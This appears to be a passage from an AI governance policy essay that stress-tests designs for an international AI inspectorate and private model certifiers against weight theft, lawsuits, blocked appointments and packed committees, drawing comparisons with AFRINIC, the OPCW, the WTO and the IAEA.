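**Theft.** Suppose ten employees can each copy a model alone, and each has a 1% chance per year of being willing to. The chance that at least one copies it within ten years is about 63%. If copying takes two people, and willing thieves always find each other, the chance falls to about 4%. The real chance would be higher, because an intelligence service that had recruited one employee would look for a second. Under either rule, the weights would be safer on the developer's premises, because a thief would also have to defeat the developer's security.

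After a theft, the agency might have to waive an inspector's immunity before national police could act. Police would face no such obstacle with the certifier, but its clients might leave as quickly as DigiNotar's did. If the certifier had deposited its findings with an escrow agent, another firm could at least take over its certificates.

If a developer sued the agency, the agency's accounts would be safe and the dispute would go to arbitration. Much would then depend on whether the arbitrators suspended the agency's decision while they heard the case. If the agency could act only after release, the developer would ask for a suspension and, if it got one, would gain by prolonging the case. A firm deadline, like the 90 days in the WTO members' substitute appeals system, would limit that advantage.

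The certifier's arbitration clause would bind the developer that signed it, but not a competitor or an injured customer. To outlast a freeze as long as AFRINIC's, the certifier would need to keep money equal to about 23% of its yearly costs where the court could not reach it. A developer refused certification might not sue, since it could hire a more lenient certifier. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this shopping around, and they call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

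**Blocked appointments.** A neutral authority could fill the agency's seats, but it could not make the state pay its dues or admit inspectors. The certifier's directors would not need any state's approval. But Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The new body's standards would need final government approval. A government could stall the body, and the accreditation of new auditors, by withholding approval. Existing accreditations should therefore remain in force until a valid decision ends them, just as directors should stay until somebody replaces them.

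**A packed committee.** States would vote for themselves in the agency, and a cap on affiliated members would mean deciding officially which states were allies. A waiting period for new members and a two-thirds majority would be more realistic. The certifier's technical committee would probably include developers' employees, whose employers would be easy to identify, so the certifier could cap each company's seats. Consultants with several clients would be harder to classify. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people moving between industry and auditing in either direction observe a cooling-off period.

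Neither body withstands all four shocks, but dividing the work between them would limit the damage. Several certifiers could test models while the agency accredited the certifiers and held no weights. A theft from one certifier would then affect only its own clients, and existing accreditations would stay in force if the agency were blocked. The agency's power to accredit would still be worth capturing, however.

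### How far the comparison holds

The other four regional registries are also private non-profits under national law, but none has lost its board as AFRINIC did. A scholar whom Barhoumi and colleagues interviewed said that all the registries had faced similar litigation and policy disputes. A single seat under local law was therefore not enough to make a registry fail. AFRINIC also had a large stock of unused addresses after the others had run out, and it had recently suffered a major theft.

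The five registries have operated for a total of about 140 years since their foundings, with one collapse. That suggests a failure rate of about 0.7% a year, but one collapse is far too few to measure the rate reliably. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 4% a year, so a registry's chance of collapse over 20 years could be well under 1% or more than half. This calculation also assumes that conditions stayed the same, but IPv4 addresses have had a substantial price for only part of that time.

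All the cases in the table are known because something went wrong. Researchers know much less about bodies that survived a thief, a lawsuit or a packed meeting. Bill Woodcock has said that other registries dismissed dishonest staff after one or a few deals, which suggests that some of their controls worked. Comparing those controls with AFRINIC's would probably teach designers more than another study of AFRINIC, and Barhoumi and colleagues warn that they cannot generalise from a single case.

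An AI inspectorate would also answer to states, whereas a registry mostly does not. It would need governments to let its inspectors in, and its most dangerous opponents might be governments that no court can punish. A registry's opponents are usually companies, and network operators could switch to a successor registry without any government's order. The OPCW and WTO cases are therefore better guides to the politics of an AI inspectorate than the AFRINIC case is.

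*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects the main objections to the nuclear comparison: AI develops faster than institutions can respond, private companies play a leading role, and governments do not agree on the risks. Some of the researchers it reviews expect several overlapping institutions rather than one agency. Overlap would be disastrous for an address register, because there must be only one, but several laboratories can test the same AI model. If other testers were already at work, a failed AI body would therefore need a successor less urgently than AFRINIC did.

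The hardest difference to overcome is in what inspectors can check. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent to the physical material that nuclear inspectors can measure, and warns that copying the IAEA without solving this problem would transfer its form without the knowledge it relies on. States can decline the IAEA's most intrusive inspections, but the agency did improve its methods after missing secret programmes in Iraq and Libya. An AI tester, however, might never find out that it had misjudged a model. Logs, escrow and verified votes protect a body's records and procedures, but they would not reveal that its experts had relied too heavily on a developer's advice.

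The comparison with AFRINIC is closest for a register of AI chips. There would have to be a single register, somebody would profit from false entries, and an insider could make them. But an inspector could visit a data centre and compare the register with the hardware. AFRINIC's auditors had no equivalent check while the stolen addresses sat unused.
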